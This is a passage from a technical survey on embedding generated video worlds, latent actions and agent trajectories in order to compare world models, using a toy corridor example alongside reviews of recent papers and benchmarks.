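Another way to reduce the influence of appearance is to embed the paths of points instead of the picture. *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (Allen, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) does this with a network called TRAJAN.

An existing tracker, BootsTAPIR, first follows many points through the video. For each point it records the horizontal and vertical position in every frame and whether something hides the point at that moment. TRAJAN receives these paths and no colors or textures. It works in several steps:

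1. A small attention network combines the positions along each path into one token, ignoring the moments when the point is hidden.
2. A fixed set of 128 learned tokens gathers information from all the path tokens, however many there are and in whatever order they come.
3. The network compresses each of the 128 tokens to 64 numbers, which gives an embedding of 8,192 numbers for the whole video.
4. During training, a decoder receives this embedding and the position of a new point at one moment. It has to predict where that point is in every other frame, and when it is hidden.

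The input paths do not include the points in the last step, so storing those paths is not enough and the embedding has to describe how the whole scene moves.

Allen and colleagues compare two videos by the straight-line distance between their embeddings. They tested this on 2,364 pairs, each with a real clip and a generated continuation of its opening frames. In one pair, the continuation looked right but moved wrongly. This pair ranked 38th closest by I3D distance, 74th by VideoMAE and 1,655th by TRAJAN. In another pair, a golfer's jacket had the wrong color but his arm moved correctly, and the TRAJAN distance was small. The Fréchet distance was more than three times as sensitive to flicker with TRAJAN's embeddings as with the alternatives.

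TRAJAN can also score a single video by how well it reconstructs the motion, on the assumption that unnatural movement is harder to reconstruct. Across 11 video generators, the ranking by this score agreed closely with people's ratings of realism, with a rank correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.07 for VideoMAE. The agreement was much weaker for individual videos, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.32 for realism and consistency. A video can also score well when it shows something physically impossible, such as a beer glass sinking smoothly into a table and disappearing, because the motion is easy to follow.

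Ignoring appearance is sometimes right for comparing worlds. Corridors A and C, the forest and the desert, should have nearly identical embeddings as long as the tracker works equally well in both. But appearance can also define the task. If one world rewards walking to a red mushroom and another rewards walking to a blue one in the same spot, the paths of the points may be the same. A lamp that turns green when the agent succeeds doesn't change the paths either. When the camera follows the agent, most of the tracked movement comes from the camera, so the embedding mainly describes the agent's route and the shape of its surroundings.

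### The same video from different tasks

Even a perfect encoder, one that kept every object, every movement and their exact order, could not distinguish corridors A and B, because they differ only in reward. Under any fixed script of key presses, both produce the same video v, so the distance between them is |f(v) − f(v)| = 0 for every encoder f. If the corridors were partly random, single videos might differ, but the two worlds would still produce each video with the same probability, so the true FVD between them would be 0 for every encoder.

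The next table compares each corridor with A, using idealized embeddings. The "full picture" embedding keeps everything visible, and the "motion only" embedding keeps just the agent's path. In the last column, an agent that has trained in each world replaces the script.

| World | "Right" twice, full picture | "Right" twice, motion only | Trained agents, motion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (opposite reward) | 0 | 0 | far |
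| C (desert) | far | 0 | 0 |
| D (controls swapped) | far | far | 0 |
| E (shaping term) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed script, a better encoder can detect new scenery and swapped controls, but it can't distinguish world A from world B. Training an agent in each world does distinguish them, because the agents walk to opposite ends. Worlds with a visible score, or a coin that vanishes when the agent earns it, would also produce different videos. In the Genie 3 experiment with SIMA 2, however, the task wasn't shown in the image, so the same key presses in the same candy store could produce the same video for two different tasks.

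## Representing what the agent's actions do

Pressing "right" twice in corridor A looks the same as pressing "left" twice in corridor D, where the controls are swapped, so the record has to include the keys pressed. The simplest way is to store each step as a triple of observation, action and next observation. A's rollout becomes (M, right, R), (R, right, R) and D's becomes (M, left, R), (R, left, R). They share no triples, so a representation that counts triples puts them at cosine distance 1, the largest possible for counts. Under a fixed script, B and E still match A, while C shares no triples with A because its frames show a desert.

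A better record would keep the action's effect and leave out the scenery. This is easy when positions are readable. For example, pressing "right" in M changes the agent's position by +1 in A, B, C and E, and by −1 in D. Generated worlds have no readable positions, but a model can learn a code, called a latent action, for what changed between two frames. Researchers developed latent actions mainly for internet video, which rarely comes with a record of key presses.

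### Inferring an action from two frames

A latent action model has two parts that train together. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, describe the standard recipe:

1. An inverse model g receives two consecutive frames and outputs a code, z = g(sₜ, sₜ₊₁).
2. A forward model p receives the code and the frames up to sₜ, and predicts sₜ₊₁.
3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the prediction error, |sₜ₊₁ − p(s₀, …, sₜ, z)|.
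4. A bottleneck limits how much information the code can hold.

The forward model already gets the scenery from the earlier frames, so the code only needs to supply what those frames don't determine. In a simple game, that is mostly the player's move. Without the bottleneck, the inverse model could put the whole second frame into the code, and the forward model could just copy it.

The first Genie, from 2024, used a discrete bottleneck, which restricted the inverse model's output to a fixed list of codes. This suits a game with a handful of buttons. Garrido and colleagues tested whether it also suits ordinary video, in which people dance, cars drive into view and leaves move in the wind. They trained models on YouTube videos, using frame embeddings from V-JEPA 2, and compared a discrete list with continuous codes of 128 numbers. They limited the information in the continuous codes either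 by adding noise or by pushing most of the numbers towards zero.

The discrete codes improved only slightly on a model with no code. When a man walked into the scene, the continuous codes carried enough information to reproduce him, though not the exact color of his shirt. With the discrete codes, he looked more like a blob.

To check for copying, Garrido and colleagues spliced videos together so that the scene changed abruptly. Every model's error at least doubled at the change, whereas a code that held the whole next frame would have let the model predict the new scene as easily as the old one. They also tested transfer by applying codes from one video to an unrelated video, inferring codes from the result and applying those to the first video. With high-capacity noisy codes, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.26 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. With the most limited discrete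 codes, it rose only from 0.32 to 0.33, but the noisy codes still gave better predictions after transfer.

In one example, codes taken from a man moving left made a flying ball stop and move left. But the codes depend on where in the picture the movement happens. In a scene with two people, the code for a walking man moved only the person standing nearest to where the walking man had been.

### From codes to controls

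A latent action is a code inferred from the frames alone, so it describes an effect without identifying whether the A or D key caused it. A world's controls are the links between keys and their effects. To represent them, one can also record the keys and average the codes that follow each key.

Suppose we code a move to the right as +1, a move to the left as −1 and no movement as 0. Starting from M, the codes for the keys "right" and "left" are (1, −1) in A, B, C and E, and (−1, 1) in D. World D is now at a distance of 2.83 from the other four, which all have the same codes. The codes no longer reflect the difference in scenery, but they still show that the controls in D are swapped.

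*Olaf-World* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses such averages to connect a game's keys to a world model that learned from video without keys. But comparing the averages across worlds requires "forward" to have roughly the same code everywhere, and the standard recipe doesn't ensure this because its loss compares each prediction only with a frame from the same clip. The model could code a move to the right as +1 in forests and −1 in deserts, and corridor C would then appear to have swapped controls.

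Olaf-World adds a reference that all clips share. A frozen video encoder gives an embedding sᵢ for each frame, and the average change over a clip of K steps is

τ = (s_K − s₀) / K.

Training then applies a learned projection to the clip's average code and aligns the result with the direction of τ. Because τ averages the changes between frames, it doesn't capture movements that the agent undoes within the clip, though 16-step clips leave little time to undo them.

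Jiang and colleagues tested Olaf-World's codes on game footage with eight labeled actions, four for moving and four for turning the camera. A linear classifier trained on first-person scenes and tested on third-person ones reached an F1 score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 using codes from AdaWorld, an earlier model. When the classifier was trained on third-person scenes and tested on first-person ones, the scores were 0.59 for Olaf-World and 0.50 for AdaWorld. Olaf-World's codes scored 0.81 and 0.83 when the viewpoint stayed the same, so their meaning still shifts considerably with the viewpoint.

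Averaging can also erase an effect that depends on position. When Garrido and colleagues trained a small network to translate a robot's commands into latent actions, it produced a code for no movement unless it also received the preceding view. Averaging over steps that start from similar views is therefore safer.

*World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Native LAM, which uses one pretrained video model as both the inverse and the forward model. To infer an action, the network processes a whole clip along with extra tokens that collect information about the motion. These extra tokens become a code of 32 tokens with 128 numbers each, compared with 3,456 tokens of 2,560 numbers each for the clip itself. To predict, the same network regenerates the clip from its first frame and the code.

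On LARY, a benchmark for recovering actions from frozen codes, Native LAM identified the type of action in 71.8% of cases, compared with 70.8% for the best earlier latent action model. It improved more on reconstructing the robot's exact movements, where the normalized error fell from 0.37 to 0.25. Two of its 46 training sources included recorded robot movements, and Li and colleagues have not yet measured how much these contributed.

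### Codes that copy and codes that do nothing

Latent actions can fail because the code contains the background or the next frame instead of the action, or because the forward model predicts without using the code. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) measures each failure separately.

One way to test whether the forward model uses the code is to predict the next frame twice, once with the inferred code and once with a code drawn at random from the data. The control gap is the difference in accuracy between the two predictions, in decibels. A gap of 10 dB means that the random code gives ten times the squared error of the inferred code.

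To measure leakage, they take several transitions with the same true action in different scenes, and use the code from scene j to predict the next frame in scene k. If Mⱼₖ is the resulting error, the leakage is

D = (Mⱼₖ − Mⱼⱼ) / (Mⱼₖ + Mⱼⱼ).

The score is 0 if the code works equally well in both scenes, and close to 1 if the code is a copy of the next frame. For example, errors of 0.01 in the original scene and 0.03 in the other give a score of 0.5. The table shows average results for Crafter, a survival game seen from above, and Ninja, a platform game.

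| Model | Control gap, Crafter | Leakage, Crafter | Control gap, Ninja | Leakage, Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaWorld | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.23 |
| LAPO | 9.14 | 0.42 | 5.27 | 0.35 |
| CoMo | 7.43 | 0.44 | 7.32 | 0.86 |
| CLAW without its penalty | 2.47 | 0.05 | 4.34 | 0.24 |
| CLAW | 8.31 | 0.28 | 9.02 | 0.17 |

AdaWorld has low leakage in Crafter, but its control gap is also small. Replacing its code with a random one barely changes the prediction, so the code has hardly anything to leak. CoMo has the opposite problem in Ninja, where its predictions depend strongly on codes that work badly in any other scene.

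To compute CLAW's penalty, the forward model makes a second prediction from the code without the current frame. A code for "move right" helps little with this prediction, but a code that contains a copied frame makes it easy. Training therefore penalizes the inverse model whenever the second prediction succeeds.

The penalty widened the control gap in all four games that Ayalew and colleagues tested, but it lowered leakage only in Ninja. Leakage rose in the other three games, and in Crafter it went from 0.05 to 0.28. The researchers say this is because the model without the penalty made little use of its codes. That is plausible for Crafter, but less so for Climber and Jumper, where that model had control gaps above 4. The evidence that the penalty makes codes more useful is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stops copying.

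Leakage matters for comparing worlds because it makes the distances between codes depend partly on scenery. In Ayalew and colleagues' examples, the nearest neighbors of an AdaWorld code mostly come from similar-looking scenes, while those of a CLAW code come from more varied scenes with the same kind of action.

Li and colleagues faced the other failure, because a pretrained video model can generate a plausible future from the first frame without using the code. In one early test, their model moved a robot arm towards a cup whether the code came from a clip of the arm grasping a tissue or from a motionless clip. They fixed this by pairing each training clip with a copy that starts from the same frame but moves differently, for example by freezing or changing speed. The model generates both from the same random noise, so only the code can account for the difference. In the finished model,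 the arm grasped the tissue when given the code from the tissue clip and stayed still when given the code from the motionless one.

Even a code with neither fault describes every visible change, whatever its cause, so only the recorded key shows what the player was trying to do. Nightfall in Crafter changes the code even when the player does nothing, and walking into an obstacle looks much like standing still. About 22% of the Crafter steps with almost no visible change had a command other than "do nothing".

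### Matched action scripts

A more direct way to isolate the effect of an action is to change it and leave everything else alone. Start the world in some state, run a script of actions and save the result. Then return to the same state, change one action and run the script again. If W(s, a) is the frame that follows action a in state s, and f is an encoder, the effect of a relative to a reference action a₀ is

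f(W(s, a)) − f(W(s, a₀)).

Nightfall happens in both runs, so it largely cancels out in the difference between them. In the corridors, replacing "left" with "right" in M moves the agent's final position two cells to the right in A and two cells to the left in D. A list of such differences for several states and actions represents the dynamics of a world.

*ActSWM* (2026) sets out two conditions for a world model that responds properly to actions. Different action sequences should lead to distinguishable futures when their consequences differ, and each action should be recoverable from the change it produces. For the first condition, it compares the recorded actions with a sequence of zeros.

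Comparing actions is difficult because it requires returning to the same state. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) proposes a measure of sensitivity to actions but restricts it to simulators, because the measure requires exact resets. A generated world can restart from the same image, but that image may show only part of the state, and the next frames can vary by chance. When CLAW generated the same upward step in Crafter ten times, the scene scrolled the same way each time, but the newly visible terrain differed. One should therefore repeat each script and count a difference between actions only if it is larger than the differences between repeats.

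*WMEVAL* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks six world models against the Unity game engine by running the same scripts in both. Its nine scenes include a billiard table, a racing car and a row of dominoes. An adapter translates each action into the controls a model accepts and matches the action's duration. Unity supplies the true positions and speeds, while vision software estimates them from the generated video.

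In a scene with a rolling mirrored ball, Project Genie and LingBot-World followed the commanded direction almost perfectly, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 1.00, but their motion differed substantially from Unity's, with relative errors of 0.77 and 0.49. In another scene, Project Genie did not follow the commanded direction, with a similarity of −0.33. Matrix-Game 2.0 responded to driving controls by moving the camera past a parked car. A representation based only on movement in the picture could easily record that as driving.

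The domino scene tests a longer chain of consequences, in which a ball rolls, hits the first domino and topples the rest. A judge model found the full chain in 3 of Project Genie's 15 rollouts and 13 of Unity's 15. Unity's two failures give a rough estimate of the judge's error rate. Yet when the questions covered single stages, 90% could be answered correctly from Project Genie's videos and 100% from Unity's. Comparing worlds one step at a time could miss differences that decide whether an agent can finish a task.

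The comparison can also use a real robot instead of Unity. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot's attempt to pick up fruit alongside a world model's prediction from the same opening view and commands. The robot missed, but the generated video shows a successful grasp. An agent training in such a world could earn reward for a movement that fails in reality.

Scripts also need a common vocabulary, since one world model may accept key presses and another a sentence or a camera path. *iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines nine ways of moving with nine ways of turning to get 81 actions, and translates each into all three formats. Its 4,900 tests come in six types. Four use action combinations of increasing difficulty, one sends the camera out and back to test memory, and one follows recorded camera paths.

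Across 14 models, those with good image quality often didn't have good control, and vice versa. CogVideoX-I2V had the most consistent brightness (0.90) but scored only 0.60 for following the commanded path. HY-World 1.5 followed the path best (0.75) and came second on brightness, so the results don't show that a model has to give up quality to gain control, although Fang and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off. AC3D, a version of CogVideoX-I2V fine-tuned for camera control, followed the path slightly less well than the original but retraced its route better.

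All 81 actions only move or turn the camera, so a script built from them can show that two candy stores have different layouts, but it can't pick up a lollipop. Scripts written in advance also rarely reach the later stages of a task, which is one reason to use rollouts by trained agents instead.

### When the world ignores the actions

Sometimes a world model does not respond to its controls. The video looks plausible but continues in much the same way whatever the agent does. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call this an action-marginalized hallucination. To test for it, they shuffle the recorded actions among clips and measure how much the prediction error changes. If the error hardly changes, the model isn't using the actions.

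*AnyGoal* (2026) explains how this can arise from the training data. If the recordings come from an agent with policy π, they show each state followed by the next with probability

T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a),

where T is the true dynamics. When the agent nearly always takes the same action in a state, a model can fit the recordings by learning T^π and leaving the action out.

In corridor A, a trained agent always presses "right", so every recording from M leads to R. A model can fit these recordings perfectly by moving the agent to R after any key. In D, a trained agent always presses "left", and its recordings can teach a model the same rule. The two generated worlds would then respond identically to every script, although the original worlds had opposite controls. The shuffling test would not reveal the problem, because each world's recordings contain only one action and shuffling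 changes nothing. To find it, someone has to try the key that the trained agent never pressed.

Hansen and Wang attribute this failure, and the other hallucinations they studied, to gaps in the training data. To fix them, they sample tasks more evenly and collect new data where the model's own signals predict errors. This let them adapt a model to unfamiliar environments using as few as 50 real trajectories. Li and colleagues' experience with the robot arm suggests that relying heavily on the first frame to predict the future can also cause the problem. Their remedy is still consistent with gaps in the data being a cause, since each pair of clips shows the model two futures from one starting point.

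An agent has nothing to learn in a corridor where both keys lead to R, because every policy earns the same total. The action effects in such worlds are all close to zero, so the worlds cluster together regardless of the tasks their designers intended. One should identify these worlds before treating closeness as a sign of similar dynamics.

A generated world can also carry out actions that the real environment wouldn't allow. Ayalew and colleagues applied a code for moving up when the agent was below a water tile in Crafter. The game would have blocked the move, but their model turned the water into sand and let the agent through. An agent trained in that model could learn that it can walk through water.

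### Visual quality and task success

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much world models help an agent choose its actions. The agent proposes several plans, and the world model generates what the agent would see under each. The agent then picks the most promising plan, acts, and repeats the process with its new observation. The tasks were to recognize a partly hidden object, find the place shown in a photograph, answer questions about a building, and control a robot arm.

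Better-looking video did not ensure more success. In the recognition task, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It succeeded 61.0% of the time with SVD, a model about a ninth of that size, which Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on actions and the views that followed. The same kind of fine-tuning raised the success rate with Wan2.1 to 62.6%. The gains were much smaller with the robot arm, where the best fine-tuned model raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%.

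Zhang and colleagues conclude that control matters more than visual quality, but their evidence is less clear. The best recognition result, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes text instructions and was not fine-tuned on actions. They also measure control by the visual similarity between the predicted and true views, so a model can improve its score by drawing the scene more accurately.

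They also warn that video generators may ignore the controls in unfamiliar environments and fall back on patterns from web video. A model that responds correctly to the controls in one generated world may therefore fail in another, so anyone comparing many worlds needs to test the controls in each one.

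## Learned embeddings of whole trajectories

A latent action describes one step, but fetching a key and opening a door can take hundreds of steps in the right order. Comparing worlds by what agents do over a whole episode requires a distance between trajectories, and some of these distances need no training.

### Edit distance and time warping

Game researchers have long compared play traces, which are logs of what a player did. *Measuring Diversity of Game Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers and found that measures of variety in games rarely use pixels directly. Some measures compare content, such as the tiles of a map, and others compare play traces or sequences of actions.

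A standard measure for sequences is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i symbols of one sequence and the first j symbols of the other. Then

D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ),

where c is 0 if symbols i and j match and 1 if they don't. Frame pooling could not distinguish the two loops through the corridor, but edit distance can. The keys for one loop are right, left, left, right, and for the other left, right, right, left. They are 3 edits apart: delete the first "right", change the second "left" to "right", and add a "left" at the end. Gamalyzer, a tool for comparing play traces from different games, uses a version of edit distance.

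Time warping instead lets one step of a sequence match several steps of the other:

W(i, j) = d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min( W(i−1, j), W(i, j−1), W(i−1, j−1) ).

If one agent goes straight from M to R and another first waits in M for two steps, their trajectories are 2 edits apart, but their warping distance is 0. Ignoring the wait is helpful if waiting doesn't matter and harmful if the world rewards speed.

Both methods require someone to choose a penalty for each mismatch. If the penalty is 1 for any two different frames, corridors A and C are as far apart as possible. Comparing keys brings A and C together but also makes D match B. The number of edits is also a poor measure of their importance. An agent that fails to pick up the key may differ from a successful one by a single action. An agent that wanders for a minute may still succeed, even though it differs by hundreds.

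A learned encoder can give more weight to some differences than to others. Which ones it favors depends on its training objective.

### Reconstructing the trajectory

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. Co-Reyes, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Consistent Trajectory Autoencoder*, applied this to trajectories. In their system, SeCTAR, a recurrent network processes the states one after another and outputs a code z. A second recurrent network, the state decoder, takes the code and the first state and tries to produce the rest. The basic loss, averaged over codes drawn from q, is

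−log p(τ | z) + KL( q(z | τ) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term is small when the reconstruction of the trajectory τ is accurate. The second measures how far q, the encoder's distribution of codes for this trajectory, differs from a fixed distribution p. Penalizing this difference limits how much information the code can hold. SeCTAR also trains a policy to act in the world given the code, and penalizes the policy for visiting states that the state decoder didn't predict.

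Rewards don't appear in this loss, so the code can reflect them only through the behavior of agents that have trained on them. The decoder already has the first state, so the code can leave out a forest that never changes. Leaving it out would help bring A and C together, but nothing penalizes a code that includes it. The loss also weights every error in the state by its size, whether or not the error matters to the task, so a swaying tree can outweigh a missing key.

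As with latent actions, the decoder may also ignore the code. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki warn in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) that the decoder may predict later states from earlier ones alone.

### Predicting the actions

In *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and Du (2025) try to sort a mixed collection of trajectories by the agent that produced each one. Like Fujikawa and colleagues, they need only the action probabilities, because all the agents act in the same world.

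Their encoder, CAAE, takes a whole trajectory of states and actions and outputs a code z. The decoder takes z and a single state and predicts the action the agent took there. The main part of the loss for one trajectory is

−Σₕ log P(aₕ | z, sₕ) + α minⱼ |μⱼ − z|²,

where the μⱼ are learned cluster centers. The second term pulls each code towards its nearest center. A related method, PG-Kmeans, uses no embedding. It trains one imitator per cluster, moves each trajectory to the cluster whose imitator would most probably have taken the same actions, and repeats.

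The table shows how well the clusters matched the true agents, measured by normalized mutual information. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the clusters carry no information about the agents. The last column comes from an ordinary autoencoder followed by K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

| Dataset | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | Autoencoder + K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
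| Ant (simulated robot) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Walker2d (simulated robot) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Diagonal (five routes to a corner) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Takeball (four balls to choose from) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pathfollowing (routes differ at the start) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Extra (special cells to visit or avoid) | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

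The autoencoder fails on Takeball even though the agents fetch different balls. Its code has to describe every random detour as well as the choice of ball, so the detours may dominate the distances between codes. But the autoencoder also scores zero on HalfCheetah, where grouping the trajectories by total reward alone scores 0.97, so it may also have trained badly.

The low scores on Pathfollowing are easier to explain. Its agents disagree only near the start, so one imitator can copy all of them with little loss. An action-prediction loss weights a difference roughly in proportion to the number of steps it affects. Kanervisto and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a doorway, where one different action can take an agent into a different part of the world.

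Embeddings can also fail to separate different worlds when the scenery is enough to predict the action. If the agent should go left in a desert version of corridor B, the decoder can predict "right" among trees and "left" on sand without using the embedding. The two worlds can then have the same embedding even though their tasks are opposite.

*On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains its encoder with a similar loss. The method first divides a trajectory into skills, each covering a stretch of steps, and encodes each skill. Averaging the skill codes recorded which skills were present but lost information about the trajectory as a whole, so the method uses a transformer to combine the codes in order.

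### Matching segments of the same trajectory

Contrastive learning needs neither a reconstruction nor a list of actions to predict. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it in CoMI-IRL. A transformer takes the states and actions of a trajectory and outputs one vector of length 1. Processing the same trajectory twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, gives two slightly different vectors, z and z⁺. The loss

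−log [ exp(cos(z, z⁺)/ρ) / Σₖ exp(cos(z, zₖ)/ρ) ]

is small when z is closer to z⁺ than to the other vectors zₖ in the batch. Here cos is cosine similarity, and ρ controls how sharply the loss separates near from far. Further terms apply the same idea to a trajectory and its segments, and to pairs of segments from one trajectory.

The segment terms pull the early and late segments of an episode close together, so they favor features that persist, such as a way of walking, over momentary ones, such as the opening of a door. Scenery also persists, so in a collection of generated worlds, the easiest way to match segments might be by their scenery, such as pairing one forest segment with another. The loss also treats every other trajectory in the batch as different, even if it comes from the same task.

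Mone and colleagues tested the encoder on simulated robots, with 100 trajectories for each behavior. One robot, Reacher, is a jointed arm that had to touch one of six targets. CoMI-IRL grouped its trajectories into twelve clusters, two for each target, depending on whether the elbow bent up or down. For the first target, the average elbow angle was −0.92 radians in one cluster and 1.96 in the other.

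The researchers see this as a strength because the method found a real difference that nobody had labeled. It would be an error for anyone sorting worlds by task, since Reacher's reward depends only on the distance from the fingertip to the target. The clusters still matched the six targets better than those K-means found in the raw trajectories, scoring 0.84 against 0.43. CoMI-IRL also scored a perfect 1.00 on Pusher and Hopper, but so did K-means when given the right number of clusters, so those results are little evidence of how good the encoder is.

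### Features from a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from its training examples, and its internal features can serve as an embedding. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, train one on short windows of states and actions. The loss is

|ε − ε_θ(τₖ, k)|²,

where τₖ is a window with noise ε added at strength k, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise. After training, they give the encoder half of the network a clean window, blank out the actions because their expert recordings have none, and scale the resulting features to length 1.

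Their method, TGE, rewards an agent for being close to an expert:

r = (1/m) Σ −log(1 + |z − z_E|/σ),

where the sum covers the m nearest expert embeddings z_E, and σ sets the scale. The reward stays informative even for behavior far from the expert's. When the training data were mostly mediocre with a few expert trajectories, an agent trained on these rewards scored 97 on Hopper, where 111 is expert level. The best earlier method scored 57. But with a different learning algorithm, TGE scored only 62, so the embedding does not account for the whole gain.

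Single-step windows did much worse, and longer ones helped until the benefit leveled off. Qu and colleagues chose 32 steps. A window that short can't include both picking up a key and opening a door a hundred steps later. The model is also trained to predict the noise in every coordinate, so the loss doesn't favor the coordinates that matter to the task.

### Separating success from failure

Outcomes provide a more direct signal. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, use them to train Precog-RM, an encoder for language agents, which act by writing text and calling software tools. A frozen text model embeds each action and each response from the environment. A small transformer then turns the sequence into 128 numbers, z. For every task, the system averages the embeddings of a few successful trajectories to get c₁ and of a few failed ones to get c₀. It estimates a new trajectory's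 probability of success as

exp(−|z − c₁|) / ( exp(−|z − c₁|) + exp(−|z − c₀|) ),

and training makes these estimates as accurate as possible.

On new customer service tasks from a benchmark it had trained on, Precog-RM ranked a random success above a random failure 93% to 95% of the time, depending on the language model behind the agent. Averaging the text embeddings and fitting a separate classifier to each task did nearly as well, at 89% to 93%. The learned encoder had a clearer advantage when labels were scarce. With two examples of each outcome, it matched or beat the best simpler method with eight.

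Precog-RM's transformer receives no information about position, so it ignores the order of events. This noticeably hurt its performance in one of nine test conditions, where it scored 87% and a simple classifier that used short sequences of steps scored 95%.

The bigger problem for comparing worlds is that every comparison in training is within a single task. The loss doesn't specify whether a success at one task should be close to or far from a success at another, so distances between tasks are a by-product of training. The encoder also didn't transfer to new kinds of tasks, doing no better than an untrained encoder on benchmarks absent from its training.

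### Measuring the distance between tasks

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning*, do use trajectory embeddings to compare tasks. Their method, ACRL, builds a curriculum that leads an agent from easy tasks to a hard target. A task is a position for the goal in a maze, and in some mazes also a position for a key. The straight-line distance between two goals is misleading when a wall separates them, so ACRL learns a distance from the agent's attempts:

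1. The current agent attempts various tasks, and ACRL keeps the trajectories whose total reward exceeds a threshold.
2. An encoder turns each transition (state, action, reward and next state) into a bell-shaped distribution with mean μₜ and variance σₜ².
3. Multiplying these distributions gives the embedding of the trajectory. The product is another bell curve, with mean z = Σ(μₜ/σₜ²) / Σ(1/σₜ²).
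4. Two decoders learn to recover the reward and the next state from the code, which trains the encoder to keep both.
5. A separate decoder learns to turn an embedding back into positions for the goal and key.

The distance between two tasks is |z₁ − z₂|. While the agent still always fails at the target task, ACRL picks mastered tasks close to the target and shifts their goals at random. Once the agent sometimes succeeds, ACRL moves the embedding of a mastered task most of the way towards the target's, and the last decoder turns the resulting embedding into a new task.

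The formula in step 3 is a weighted average, so it discards the order of the transitions, just as frame pooling discards the order of frames. Wen and colleagues accept this because an unordered set of transitions is enough to infer the rewards and dynamics. That argument is sound if each state shows whether the agent has the key, but weaker otherwise.

In one maze, the goals (5, 2) and (7, 2) were two cells apart with a wall between them, while (5, 8) was six cells from (5, 2) on the same side. The embeddings placed (5, 2) closer to (5, 8) than to (7, 2), matching how hard it was to get from one to the other. Across a set of such mazes, agents trained with ACRL reached a good score on the target sooner than agents trained with seven alternatives, including random tasks. CURROT, which uses straight-line distance, moved its goals up against a wall, and its agent had trouble learning the target.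 Removing either the reward decoder or the next-state decoder from ACRL made learning worse.

The embeddings guided only a quarter of the training tasks in these mazes, and the rest were random. When Wen and colleagues raised the share to three quarters or more, learning slowed considerably. They also report that the embeddings behave like points in a flat plane, since their variation is clearly above zero in only two directions. But each embedding in the maze they analyzed consisted of two numbers, so a third direction was impossible.

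A simplified version of this encoder shows how recording rewards affects the corridors' embeddings. It codes each step by the agent's new position (−1 for L, 0 for M, 1 for R) and its reward, then averages these values over two steps. The table gives each world's distance from A.

| World | Script: "right" twice | Agent trained in each world |
|---|---|---|
| B (opposite reward) | 1 | 2 |
| C (desert) | 0 | 0 |
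| D (controls swapped) | 2.24 | 0 |
| E (shaping term) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Even a fixed script now distinguishes A from B. C is at distance 0 only because the code uses positions, and an encoder that takes frames as input would have to learn to ignore the desert. World E is close to A only because its shaping term is small. If the value of each cell were ten times as large, the rewards for the two steps would be 9 and −1, and E would be at distance 3 from A, farther than B in either column. The best behavior would remain the same in E as in A.

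### Telling worlds apart instead of agents

Most of these encoders, with the exception of ACRL, learned to distinguish behaviors within one world. When every training trajectory comes from the same world, a network can store the dynamics in its weights and leave them out of the embedding. Kanervisto and colleagues state that their methods for comparing agents require all the agents to share the same environment. An embedding for comparing worlds should instead capture the differences between the worlds, which the agents' individual habits obscure.

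The encoder, episode length and number of rollouts must therefore be the same for every world. There are two ways to keep the agent fixed. The same policy can run in every world, in which case the record has to include the rewards. Or every agent can train with the same procedure and the same amount of practice, but then some of what each agent learns depends on chance. For example, one Reacher agent may learn to bend its elbow up and another down, although both have the same task.

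A solution is to train several agents in each world and subtract the variation among them:

Δ(A, B) = d̄(A, B) − ½ [ d̄(A, A) + d̄(B, B) ].

Here d̄(A, B) is the average distance between a trajectory from A and one from B, and d̄(A, A) is the average distance between trajectories of two separately trained agents in A. Suppose two worlds have the same task, half the agents in each bend the elbow up and half bend it down, and the distance between the two postures is 4. Two randomly chosen agents differ in posture half the time, so all three averages are 2 and Δ is 0. Comparing only one agent from each world would give 0 or 4, depending on which agents were picked.

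Sharing an encoder across environments also requires their inputs to have the same format. In Wen and colleagues' grid mazes, an observation has 147 numbers and the agent chooses among six actions. In their U-shaped maze, the agent receives its speed, its position and a small map of its surroundings, and its actions are continuous. An encoder built for one can't take the other's trajectories. SeCTAR's encoder leaves out the actions, so only the states have to match.

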